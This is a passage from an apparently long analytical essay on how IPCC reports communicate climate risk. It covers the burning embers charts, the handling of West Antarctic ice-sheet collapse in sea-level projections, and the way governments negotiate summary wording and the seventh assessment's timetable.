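The temperature at which very high risk begins fell by about a degree in eight years, to a level the world was already approaching. The IPCC's 2018 special report gives one reason, projecting that 70 to 90 per cent of warm-water coral reefs would be lost at 1.5 °C of warming and more than 99 per cent at 2 °C. But the people making the judgements and their procedure also changed between charts, and the definition of red had become stricter since 2001. Mahony and Hulme make a similar point about the 2009 version, in which the red moved lower because scientists' judgements had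 changed, not the risks themselves. Readers cannot tell from the finished charts alone how much of a shift comes from the evidence on reefs and how much from the procedure.

### Judgements inside the columns

The chart gives readers much more freedom than the 1995 damage total did. Someone who thinks it is wrong to add up dollars across countries can ignore the fourth column and still use the rest. This was deliberate. The 2001 report says that readers can use any of the reasons alone or in combination, and it declines to rank them.

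The 2001 report deliberately left the chart's five columns uncombined, but their shared colours made them easy to combine. In a 2004 paper, Michael Mastrandrea and Schneider marked the temperature at which each column turned red, treated the five marks as a probability distribution, and called the result a "consensus estimate" of dangerous interference. They then calculated that climate policy could cut the chance of crossing the threshold from about 45 per cent to almost nothing. Their method weights the columns equally, so the column that matters most to a reader concerned about island states counts for only a fifth of the result. Their threshold was also about 1.5 °C above the European Union's limit of 2 °C.

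Choosing the columns also involves judgement. According to Mahony's interviews, large-scale singular events got a column mainly because one member of the team worked on tipping points. When Gary Yohe, an economist and co-author of the 2009 paper, drew a version for the United States in 2010, he added a sixth column for national security, using research from the Department of Defense. He argued that scientists could direct decision-makers to critical issues without making value judgements for them. His added column is hard to reconcile with that argument, since a health ministry or a farmers' union might have chosen a different one.

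Finding a common unit is also a problem within a single column. Smith and colleagues started yellow in the aggregate column at about 1 °C because of the number of people climate change would harm, but they used the point at which market benefits decline to set the upper limit for red. They said that a measure other than money could justify an earlier red, so where the column changes colour depends on the measure used.

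The geographer Diana Liverman objected that bars drawn for the whole globe hide where the harm falls. The 2022 report partly addressed this by adding columns for particular ecosystems and regions, and for health under limited, incomplete and proactive adaptation. The health columns also address a weakness acknowledged in the 2009 paper, whose colours did not account for measures people might plan in advance, such as new crop varieties or coastal defences.

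The hardest criticism to answer comes from Mahony and Hulme, who argue that an outsider can't see how the team turned evidence into colours. They accept that no assessment of such risks could be perfectly objective, and they credit the team with saying so. The 2022 procedure is an improvement because it records a range and a confidence level that other scientists can dispute. But readers still can't rerun a column with different weights, as Meyer and Cooper could with the 1995 damage figures.

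People still draw opposite conclusions from burning embers charts. In 2009 Greenpeace Australia told readers to follow the 3 °C line on the updated chart to see where current policy was heading, and concluded that it was well into the danger zone. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) compares a selection of the 2022 charts with lower projections of warming, finds mostly moderate risks until 2050, and concludes that adaptation may be fairly affordable. Much of this disagreement is about how much the world will warm, which the charts are not meant to predict.

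## Ice-sheet collapse and other unlikely disasters in climate reports

A team can colour a column of the burning embers chart by judgement, but sea-wall builders need a height in metres. The IPCC's physical science group has published sea-level projections since 1990 without a reliable model of how fast the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. The group left rapid ice loss out of its main range in 2007, put it in a caveat in 2013, and drew it as a separate line on the main chart in 2021.

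### Why the ice is hard to model

Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. Floating ice shelves at its edges hold back the glaciers behind them, and when a shelf thins or breaks up, those glaciers flow faster into the sea. Where the ground slopes down inland, a retreating glacier's edge reaches deeper water and thicker ice, so it loses ice faster and retreats further. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. Some also propose marine ice cliff instability, in which the loss of a shelf exposes cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight. The ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 m, though even a rapid collapse would probably take centuries.

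The glaciologist John Mercer warned of a "threat of disaster" from West Antarctica in 1978. In its first three reports, the IPCC judged a major collapse by 2100 "unlikely", then of "low" likelihood, then "very unlikely", and left rapid ice loss out of its sea-level tables. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) points out that the IPCC treated the collapse as improbable when the larger problem was that experts had no agreed way to estimate its probability. In early 2002, after the third report, much of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula disintegrated within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Ice-sheet models at the time could not reproduce either event.

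### The 2007 range

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 m between 1980–1999 and the 2090s across six emissions scenarios, and by 0.26 to 0.59 m under the highest. Most of the projected rise comes from sea water expanding as it warms, and most of the rest from mountain glaciers. For the ice sheets, the panel counted changes in snowfall and surface melting. It also assumed that glaciers that had recently sped up would keep their new pace, which adds about 3.5 cm over 110 years. It did not count any further acceleration.

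The IPCC's 2007 report estimated how much faster ice flow might add to sea-level rise. If ice discharge grew in proportion to global temperature, the top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m, bringing it to about 0.76 m in the highest scenario. If the recent speed-up was temporary, the projections would fall by 0.02 m. The report listed the larger figures in a separate row of the chapter's table and left them out of the total because the panel could not judge how likely any of these cases was.

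They gave two reasons. Records of past sea level were shorter and less certain than temperature records, so they constrained the projections less, and the methods for land ice had errors of unknown size. In the technical summary they wrote that models of key processes behind rapid ice loss "do not yet exist". They also acknowledged that the known causes of sea-level rise fell about 0.7 mm a year short of the 1.8 mm a year observed between 1961 and 2003, which might mean the projections were too low.

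Little of this reached the summary for policymakers. Its table gave the ranges under a heading that said they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text warned that larger values could not be ruled out. The 2001 range had gone higher, to 0.88 m, so anyone comparing the two summaries might conclude that the danger had shrunk. The full chapter explained that the range had narrowed because of a different treatment of uncertainties, and that the 2001 method would have produced similar ranges with the same treatment.

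### The dispute in *Science*

That September, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Once a summary contains a number, policymakers anchor on it. They noted that the 2007 summary had also dropped West Antarctica from its discussion of later centuries, although the 2001 summary had given an estimate. The IPCC could have used methods that do not depend on ice-sheet models, such as statistical analysis of past sea level for this century and structured interviews with experts for the longer term.

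Oppenheimer and colleagues cited the ozone layer as a precedent. Assessments before 1985 used models that left out certain chemical reactions because most researchers had discounted them. Those reactions turned out to cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted governments to commission short reports on particular dangers, perhaps from competing teams, and thought a full assessment might be needed no more than once a decade.

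In January 2008, Solomon, Alley and three colleagues, all of whom had worked on the 2007 report, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They called several of the critics' statements misleading and pointed to the passages in the summary that warned of larger rises. In their *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer and colleagues did not deny that the summary contained these warnings, but argued that readers give a prominent table more weight than a verbal qualification: "Numbers are powerful, grabbing the readers' attention, whereas qualifications are often ignored."

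The IPCC had no sound basis for estimating a probability, and some experts called its refusal to give one courageous. But it had a rough figure for faster ice flow and could have put it in the summary table, labelled as illustrative. Some careful users found the figure anyway. A 2009 British assessment compared its independently developed high-end scenario with the 2007 projections plus the extra ice discharge.

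### Do assessments lean towards caution?

In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed scientists and compared IPCC documents to learn how the 2007 report came to give no estimate for West Antarctica. The scientists agreed that the main cause was new observations, which showed the ice changing in ways the models had not predicted. The study also found that new writing teams and a new chapter structure had made the uncertainty harder to handle.

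The most useful evidence from O'Reilly and colleagues is a comparison with other author teams in the same assessment. The team working on climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, also lacked agreement but published the whole spread of estimates. The impacts group gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its confidence in it. So the IPCC's rules did not force the physical science team to leave out an estimate. But nobody the researchers interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, which weakens the original charge in *Science*. O'Reilly and colleagues allow that the team may have been right not to force agreement. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, saw no misconduct either. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she wrote that she would prefer the full range of plausible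 scenarios, including rough calculations, with a verbal judgement of likelihood where possible.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), the same three researchers and the historian Keynyn Brysse propose more broadly that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and fear being accused of crying wolf, and so demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) had made a similar argument about sea level. His impression was that scientists who played down Mercer's warning had gained more authority and research money than those who took it seriously.

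Brysse and colleagues first gathered published comparisons of IPCC projections with later events. One found that sea level rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, while the 2001 report had projected less than 2 mm. Another found that Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking faster than any model in the 2007 report had simulated. Warming was within the projected range, towards the top. The IPCC's 1990 report, however, had projected more warming and more sea-level rise than occurred.

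In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter turned out warm, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Between 2008 and 2011, researchers interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes were worse than the ones the IPCC had published. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

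Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate modeller, doubts the thesis. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, Schmidt (2019) called the examples "weak tea" as evidence of a fear of drama. He thinks they show that scientists prefer numbers to qualitative reasoning and should attach better caveats to predictions. He also points to researchers who made dramatic forecasts on thin evidence, including some who predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve. He says he criticised them because their forecasts lacked a physical basis. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg objected to a stronger popular version of the claim, arguing that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

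The evidence that climate assessments lean towards caution is suggestive at best. Several of the comparisons use the same few measures, especially sea level, and some use the same data. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons cover a small share of all climate projections and that other explanations are possible. They also count the 2007 decision on West Antarctica as an example, although nobody will know for decades whether the range was too low. Sea-level projections from the 2013 report have so far matched observations closely, which does not suggest a permanent bias. Even if Schmidt's explanation is right, authors who prefer numbers will still tend to omit harms they cannot quantify, whether or not they fear drama.

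### Deep uncertainty

Experts face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. Kopp and colleagues quote a widely used definition, from a 2003 book by Robert Lempert and others, that also covers disagreement over how to value the outcomes, as in the 1995 dispute over the value of a life.

Suppose a port can spend $1 billion on a barrier that will prevent $10 billion of damage if the sea rises by more than 1.5 m (all these numbers are invented). One ice-sheet model puts the chance of that rise at 2 per cent, so the barrier's expected benefit is only $0.2 billion and the port should not build it. The port should build if it uses another model that puts the chance at 30 per cent, because the expected benefit is then $3 billion. Averaging the two models would settle the question only if the port knew how much to trust each, and experts disagree about that.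 The port might do better to build a cheap foundation now, monitor the ice sheet and raise the barrier later if needed, a sequence planners call an adaptation pathway.

Ranking harms by expected deaths or dollars is unreliable for ice-sheet collapse because the calculation needs a probability, and estimates of that probability can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on the model.

### From a caveat to a dashed line

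In 2013 the IPCC returned to giving "likely" ranges for sea-level rise, which for the highest emissions ran from 0.52 to 0.98 m by 2100. It dealt with Antarctica in a caveat, repeated in the summary's table, that only a collapse of the parts of the ice sheet that rest below sea level could push the rise well above the likely range this century. The IPCC had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than "several tenths of a meter" in that time.

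Kopp and colleagues checked how other people used these statements. They found five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC author on the team to explain them. The IPCC had used "likely" to mean a probability of about 66 per cent, but four of the five assessments treated it as 90 per cent, and none used the intended meaning. Four also tried to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as a reason. Five reports are a small sample, and Oppenheimer co-wrote the study, but the result supports his 2008 argument that people repeat numbers without their qualifications. The study also shows that local experts often knew about the danger from other sources.

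In a 2019 special report on the ocean and frozen regions, the IPCC used the term "deep uncertainty" for the Antarctic ice sheet after 2100. It said planners could use the likely range of sea-level rise for projects that are easy to alter. For critical infrastructure, they might also consider higher figures that scientists hold with less confidence.

The 2021 report used several sets of sea-level projections that differed in their treatment of the ice sheets. Two used results from groups of ice-sheet models. Another used the one Antarctic model that includes collapsing ice cliffs, and another used a survey in which ice-sheet experts gave their own probabilities. The report combined the sets into a single range, from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd. For example, if one method gives 0.6 to 0.9 m and another gives 0.7 to 1.6 m, the combined range is 0.6 to 1.6 m. Under either method,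 there is at least a 66 per cent chance that the true value lies within the combined range, which is wider when the methods' results differ more.

The groups of models alone produced the "likely" ranges, in which the authors had medium confidence. Adding the cliff model and the expert survey produced a much wider box, in which they had low confidence and to which they attached no likelihood term. The IPCC's 2021 summary gives these figures, measured from the average for 1995–2014:

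| Emissions scenario | Rise by 2100 | Rise by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low, likely range | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.37–0.86 m |
| Low, likely range | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.46–0.99 m |
| Intermediate, likely range | 0.44–0.76 m | 0.66–1.33 m |
| Very high, likely range | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |
| Very high, with ice-sheet instability (low confidence) | Approaching 2 m | Approaching 5 m |

The last row is the IPCC's "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an outcome could happen. This one combines strong warming, the early break-up of ice shelves, both kinds of Antarctic instability and faster losses from Greenland. The summary's chart shows it as a dashed curve beside the shaded likely ranges. According to the caption, the curve "does not constitute part of a likely range" because of low confidence in the projections. In the text, the authors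 and governments agreed that a rise of this size "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes".

The IPCC defines a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome as one whose probability is low "or not well known". Kopp and colleagues, who include several of the chapter's authors, explain that for ice sheets the second half of the definition is the part that matters. The storyline's name is therefore easy to misread as a judgement that the outcome is improbable. The dashed curve is not a worst case, because it follows the highest of the 83rd percentiles, and the method that produced it leaves a 17 per cent chance of an even larger rise.

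*Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* assigns high confidence to the finding that the probability of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes rises with warming, but is less certain about the size of the risk. It assigns medium confidence to the finding that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, will not collapse abruptly before 2100. It also describes the effects of a collapse, including drier conditions in Europe and weaker monsoons in Africa and Asia. Because confidence terms carry no probabilities, readers cannot tell whether the chance of a collapse by then is nearer 1 per cent or 20.

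RealClimate (2021), a blog written by climate scientists, welcomed the use of expert surveys, one of which the post's author had helped to run, and stressed that the extra uncertainty is all on the high side. The storyline's creators acknowledge that they had enough studies to produce low-confidence projections only for the low and very high emissions scenarios. Current policies lead to emissions between the two, so a coastal planner cannot use the storyline to see what ice-sheet instability might do on the path the world is following.

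The report changed planning in at least one country. In 2017, a US government task force used 2.5 m of sea-level rise by 2100 as its highest scenario. In 2022 it lowered this to 2 m, based on the IPCC's assessment. Putting a number on an extreme outcome can therefore lower the figure that planners prepare for as well as raise it.

### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

Sea level is one of the easier extremes to report because it can be measured and mapped. In August 2022 Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and ten colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had neglected catastrophic outcomes more generally. One of the ten was Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who had worked on the 2001 burning embers chapter. The group wrote that research had concentrated on warming of 1.5 to 2 °C and that far less dealt with 3 °C or more. They were especially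 concerned about harms that compound one another, such as a crop failure that sets off a war, because studies of single impacts miss them. They proposed a research programme on mass deaths, extinctions and the breakdown of societies, and asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. Their case does not depend on such outcomes being probable, since a government can have reason to prepare for a disaster it does not expect.

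Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They argued that climate studies already relied too much on extreme emissions scenarios that had become implausible, and that exaggerating the danger could itself do harm. Kemp and his co-authors answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

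Burgess and colleagues mainly disputed how much the world will emit, while Kemp and colleagues mainly asked what a given amount of warming could do. The criticism about emissions applies to the IPCC's ice-sheet storyline, because it combines very high emissions with a severe response from the ice. It applies less to studies of around 3 °C of warming, which is close to where current policies lead.

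Schmidt's test for worst cases would help both sides. He argues that scientists should take plausible extremes seriously and rule out impossible ones, such as a sudden release of enough methane to transform the climate, because time spent on those is wasted. A panel can apply this test without probabilities, but somebody still has to decide what is plausible. The 2021 report included ice-cliff collapse, for which evidence was limited and agreement was low, with a label showing low confidence.

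### Tipping points in the seventh assessment

In February 2025, governments meeting in Hangzhou agreed an outline for the physical science report that gives these outcomes their own chapter, the eighth of ten. It will cover abrupt changes, low-likelihood, high-impact events and "critical thresholds, including tipping points". A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The 2021 report spread this material over several chapters and boxes. Kemp and colleagues did not get the special report they wanted, because the only one in this cycle is on cities.

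A dedicated chapter makes it harder for authors to drop an outcome because their models cannot estimate it, as happened with rapid ice loss in 2007. But planners who read only the sea-level projections may miss a warning in another chapter, so the authors will need to repeat the figures in both places. The outline does not specify how they should express the chances of these outcomes, and the governments' dispute over the timetable has left it unclear when the report will appear.

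The new chapter will have to cover ice-sheet research published since 2021. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated the loss of the ice shelf in front of Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica, and found that the glacier's ice cliffs would probably not undergo runaway collapse this century. This weakens the case for the process behind some of the highest projections of sea-level rise, though the study concerns only one glacier and one kind of instability.

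Evidence about the longer term has become more worrying. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) estimates that ice sheets added about 11.9 mm to sea level between 2006 and 2018, four times the rate of the 1990s, while mountain glaciers added 7.5 mm. In 2025, Tim van den Akker and colleagues adjusted an ice-sheet model to match the losses satellites have measured, then ran it without any further warming. Thwaites and neighbouring Pine Island Glacier still collapsed in the model, slowly for several centuries and then much faster.

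If both results hold up, they may justify lowering the dashed curve for 2100 in the seventh assessment while treating several metres of sea-level rise over later centuries as a likely consequence of present temperatures. That later rise would be neither abrupt nor unlikely, so it would fit awkwardly in a chapter on abrupt changes and low-likelihood events.

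## Governments and the wording of climate summaries

Governments had to approve the dashed curve for ice-sheet collapse before it was published in 2021. Their delegates spent almost two weeks online reviewing the summary that contains it, and they could have held up any sentence or figure. At other approval meetings, delegates have cut material on who caused the harm.

### In the approval meeting

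A working group's approval session normally takes about five days. Hughes, who interviewed participants and observed sessions, reports that delegations sit in alphabetical order with the authors at the back, and that a screen at the front shows the text with the passage under discussion in yellow. Governments often receive the final draft a day before the session opens, and sometimes only an hour before. The co-chairs time the release carefully, because governments can use extra time to prepare objections but complain at the start of the week if the draft arrives late.

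When the meeting reaches a passage, the authors responsible for it join the co-chairs on the podium and explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the underlying chapter supports them. *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023), by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an IISD reporting service whose writers sit in the room, describes this process at the March 2023 meeting in Interlaken, Switzerland, that approved the sixth assessment's synthesis report. Iran suggested mentioning natural causes of warming, and an author objected that they contribute very little. Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" label, and India wanted the whole sentence deleted. The chair, Hoesung Lee, reminded them that the authors decide on such labels, and the sentence stayed with one change of terminology.

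Authors can block claims that their chapters do not support, but they have much less power to keep claims that the chapters do support. The summary has to condense thousands of pages into a few dozen, so a delegate can get a sentence removed without calling it false, just by saying that it is out of context, too detailed or less relevant than something else.

If the plenary cannot agree on a passage, the chair sends it to a contact group, which is a scheduled side meeting with two chairs, or to a "huddle", which may take place in a corridor. There the objecting governments and the authors look for wording they can both accept. The Bulletin names the countries that speak in plenary but not those that speak in these smaller groups, so the public record has the least detail on how delegates settle the hardest passages.

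A delegation can ask for the same qualifying word wherever a subject comes up, or raise so many points that time runs short and deleting text becomes the easiest way to finish. It can also stay away from a contact group and then reject the result. In Madrid in 1995, at the session on the physical science summary, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al Sabban objected to text that a contact group had already agreed. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper and pointed out that no Saudi delegate had come to the group. Al Sabban answered that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". He gave way when Saudi Arabia faced being the only country named in a footnote as a dissenter, a threat that only works against a delegation that is alone.

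Taking part in these negotiations requires staff. Hughes counted 177 countries that attended at least one of five synthesis approvals, and 104 sent a single delegate, who cannot sit in two contact groups at once. In the sixth assessment's working group sessions, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the interventions the Bulletin recorded. Small countries can still have an effect if they specialise. Three Caribbean states made 6 per cent of the interventions, often in support of the authors. But the Interlaken meeting ran two days over, and many delegates from developing countries had to catch flights before it finished. One delegate, close to tears, told the room that "the ones struggling the most are the ones that are leaving".

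### How much the text changes

The best measurements come from Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They compared the summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments before and after the approval sessions, and scored both versions for ease of reading. They also followed one summary, on impacts, through its entire revision.

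The summaries grew by 17 to 53 per cent during approval. Some became easier to read and others did not, and overall they were about as readable as other professionally edited assessment summaries. In the summary that Mach and colleagues followed throughout, authors made most of the changes before the session opened, in response to written comments and mainly to improve clarity and scientific rigour. During the session, delegates pushed for policy relevance, a fuller range of examples and more nuance in the expert judgements.

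This is good evidence that governments do not routinely remove much of the substance from the text, but it comes from insiders. Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the impacts group. The evidence also concerns that group's summary, which is less contentious than one about who should cut emissions. A word count can hide deletions, because additions offset them. The fifth assessment's mitigation summary lost four figures and all the accompanying text, which its final length alone would not reveal.

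Approval can also cause problems by making a summary longer. The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval and is the longest the IPCC has produced. Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to slow the message down by burying it. That may be right, but it is hard to show, because a delegate who wants to bury a finding and one who wants to add an example from their own country would both ask for more text.

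### Berlin, April 2014

The figures removed in 2014 grouped countries by income and showed how much each group emitted. The 1992 UN climate convention instead has a fixed list of industrialised countries, known as Annex I, which were expected to lead on reducing emissions. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Chad are all off that list. Grouping by income would put Singapore and Saudi Arabia with Germany. It would put China, whose emissions were growing rapidly, in an upper-middle-income group with countries such as Brazil, Mexico and South Africa.

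In the written comments on the draft that Hughes reproduces, developed countries wanted more on present and future emissions. One complained that the draft left out the role of Asian coal. Another rejected a statement that developed countries "bear much of the causal responsibility", on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of all greenhouse gases emitted since 1850. China wanted the draft to include cumulative emissions per person. Both requests had a factual basis. The two groups look about equally responsible when judged by total emissions since 1850, but developed countries have roughly a fifth of the world's people, so their 52 per cent share means that they emitted more than four times as much per head.

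A contact group worked on the passage for three days without agreement, and the meeting deleted it. Governments opposed to the income categories said policymakers would use them in negotiating the climate treaty that became the 2015 Paris Agreement. Some of the authors then published the deleted figures in *Science*.

Governments also cut most of the text on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led that chapter, published his letter to the working group's co-chairs and gave an almost hour-by-hour account in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins, 2014). The plenary reached his section at about 10 p.m. on the last scheduled evening, and the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to agree on it. The group reached agreement by removing almost 75 per cent of the text, including nearly all the examples, and the plenary approved the rest at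 about 3 a.m. Some of his colleagues joked that the document should be called the "Summary by Policymakers". In more than one case, a sentence was removed because one or two countries disliked it.

Stavins did not blame particular countries. Many delegates in the contact group also negotiated for their governments in the UN climate talks, and the section assessed research on those talks. He called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". He also stressed that governments had not changed the chapters or the longer technical summary, and he urged the IPCC to direct readers to them.

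Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had all worked on the report, defended the process in *Science*. They argued that how authors present data has political implications, so objections to the presentation are not necessarily attacks on the science. Their argument is strong for the country groups, because the emissions data don't determine whether to sort countries by treaty status, income or emissions per head. The report used one scheme in a summary that every delegation had to approve. Printing two or three side by side would have given delegates less to object to, though the emerging economies might have refused any chart with income in it.

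The defence is weaker for Stavins's section. Delegates there were deciding whether readers would see assessments of agreements they had negotiated themselves, rather than choosing between equally fair ways to show the same numbers.

### Losses, fairness, fossil fuels and diets

The same disputes recurred in the sixth assessment's summaries on impacts and mitigation (2022) and in its synthesis (2023). Meeting reports show who asked for what in some of these disputes, but press accounts of the others rely on leaked documents from an earlier stage of the process.

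"Loss and Damage", capitalized, is the strand of the UN climate talks in which vulnerable countries seek money for harm they cannot adapt to. The IPCC summaries instead use "losses and damages", plural and in lower case, which they define as observed harm and projected risk, whether economic or not. Governments approved the statement that climate change has already caused widespread losses and damages to people and nature. They also agreed that existing financial and institutional arrangements do not deal with them comprehensively. Caribbean delegates spoke often on the subject. Using a separate term let governments include a contested harm in the summary without settling who should pay for it.

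The record of one dispute over fairness is unusually clear. The draft synthesis gave the share of historical carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 to 2019. India, supported by Saudi Arabia, China, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico, asked the meeting to restore the share from before 1990 as well. New Zealand, the United States and Australia stressed that emissions had accelerated since 1990. The report's authors confirmed that both figures were accurate and that including both would only make the text longer. The Panel printed both, 58 per cent before 1990 and 42 per cent after. The headline statement also refers to "unequal historical and ongoing contributions". In this case, the text grew, as Mach and colleagues had measured, because it included the figures both sides wanted.

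A few lines earlier, five countries had wanted to delete a phrase in brackets that named carbon dioxide and methane as the main warming gases. Carbon dioxide comes mostly from fossil fuels, and much methane comes from cattle, rice fields and gas leaks, so naming them points to particular industries. After a small group discussed it, delegates removed the phrase and added a footnote giving each gas's exact contribution.

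The meeting reports show the qualifying-word tactic being used on fossil fuels. Hughes found that Saudi Arabia asked to insert "unabated" on seven recorded occasions during the 2022 mitigation approval. The word confines a statement to fossil fuels burned without measures such as carbon capture. The authors added a footnote with a demanding definition, under which a power plant, for example, counts as abated if it captures at least 90 per cent of its carbon dioxide. Few plants come close to that, so the word exempts little, though readers who skip the footnote may think it exempts a lot. Governments also accepted, in the synthesis, that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would by itself emit more than the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C unless operators abate more of its emissions.

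In October 2021, the BBC and Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, reported on leaked comments that governments and others had sent in on a draft of the mitigation report. An adviser to the Saudi oil ministry asked the authors to remove phrases about the need for urgent action. Argentina and Brazil, both large beef exporters, wanted them to delete or soften passages on plant-based diets.

Activist scientists had leaked a draft of the summary itself that August. According to the draft, plant-based diets could cut emissions by up to half compared with an emission-intensive Western diet. The approved text recommends "balanced, sustainable healthy diets", and a footnote explains that these include plant-based foods and animal products from low-emission systems. Some press reports in 2023 concluded that the two countries, or their meat industries, had got the recommendation removed.

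The leaks show the requests and the earlier wording, which make that conclusion plausible, but they do not show who changed the sentence or when. In the roughly seven months between the leaked draft and the approval session, authors rewrote the summary in response to comments from many governments and experts. Mach and colleagues found that most changes happen at this stage. An author who thought "plant-based" too blunt for regions where people eat little meat could have made the same edit without pressure from Argentina.

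### Whether approval binds governments

Supporters of approval argue that a government cannot later disown a text it agreed sentence by sentence. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments "have full ownership" of the report's contents. Katharine Mach made the same case in a press release, *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016), but conceded that the process is exhausting. Field called it "a little jewel" in an interview for Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Approval also gives a say to countries that had little part in the drafting. In the fifth and sixth assessments, 14 countries supplied 60 per cent of the summaries' drafting authors.

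The argument that approval gives governments ownership of a summary was tested publicly in December 2018, when the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the special report on 1.5 °C. Governments had approved the report's summary two months earlier, but this had not committed the four to the report in any useful sense. Still, the dispute was over a verb in a conference decision, and none of them could say it had never agreed to the findings. Approval seems to make it more awkward for governments to deny findings, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

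In response, critics can point to the conflict of interest Stavins described, the empty seats on the last night, and the fact that the most determined government has the most influence on a sentence. Under Stavins's remedy, the IPCC would direct readers to the technical summary, which gives a better account of the research, but a finance minister could more easily dismiss it as the opinion of some professors.

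### The standoff over the seventh assessment

Since 2024, governments have used the same need for consensus to contest the schedule for the IPCC's reports. Countries that signed the Paris Agreement review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the next one ends at the COP33 climate conference in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports ready for it. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule protects scientific rigour, eases the burden on reviewers and lets more countries take part.

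At Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists for Third World Network:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
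| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Governments could not agree on a timetable, and the IPCC chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting. It was the sixth session in a row to end without one. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) quoted a climate envoy from a Pacific island state who called the delay a "travesty" and said that islanders needed the science to save lives.

Bomzan also reports that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Under every option, only the physical science report would be out by then. Options 1 and 4 would still get the other two reports to ministers before the conference, which matters, but the fast and slow schedules differ less than either side suggests. There is also some reason to go slowly. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and a country with two or three climate scientists cannot review three reports at once. Still, option 3 would give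 the stocktake an updated account of warming but not of the damage, and the countries most exposed to the damage are among those asking for a faster schedule.

Governments then also objected to budgets that implied a timetable they opposed. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC's secretariat could not have spent the funds it already held. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the three-day online session reports that it ended early on 4 December with a partial budget for the year, which Skea called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand about unreliable power and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments will next try to agree a timetable in March, in Singapore. Skea had said in April that publishing everything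 by the end of 2028 would need a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted more time have largely got it without a vote or an agreed text.

### The United States leaves

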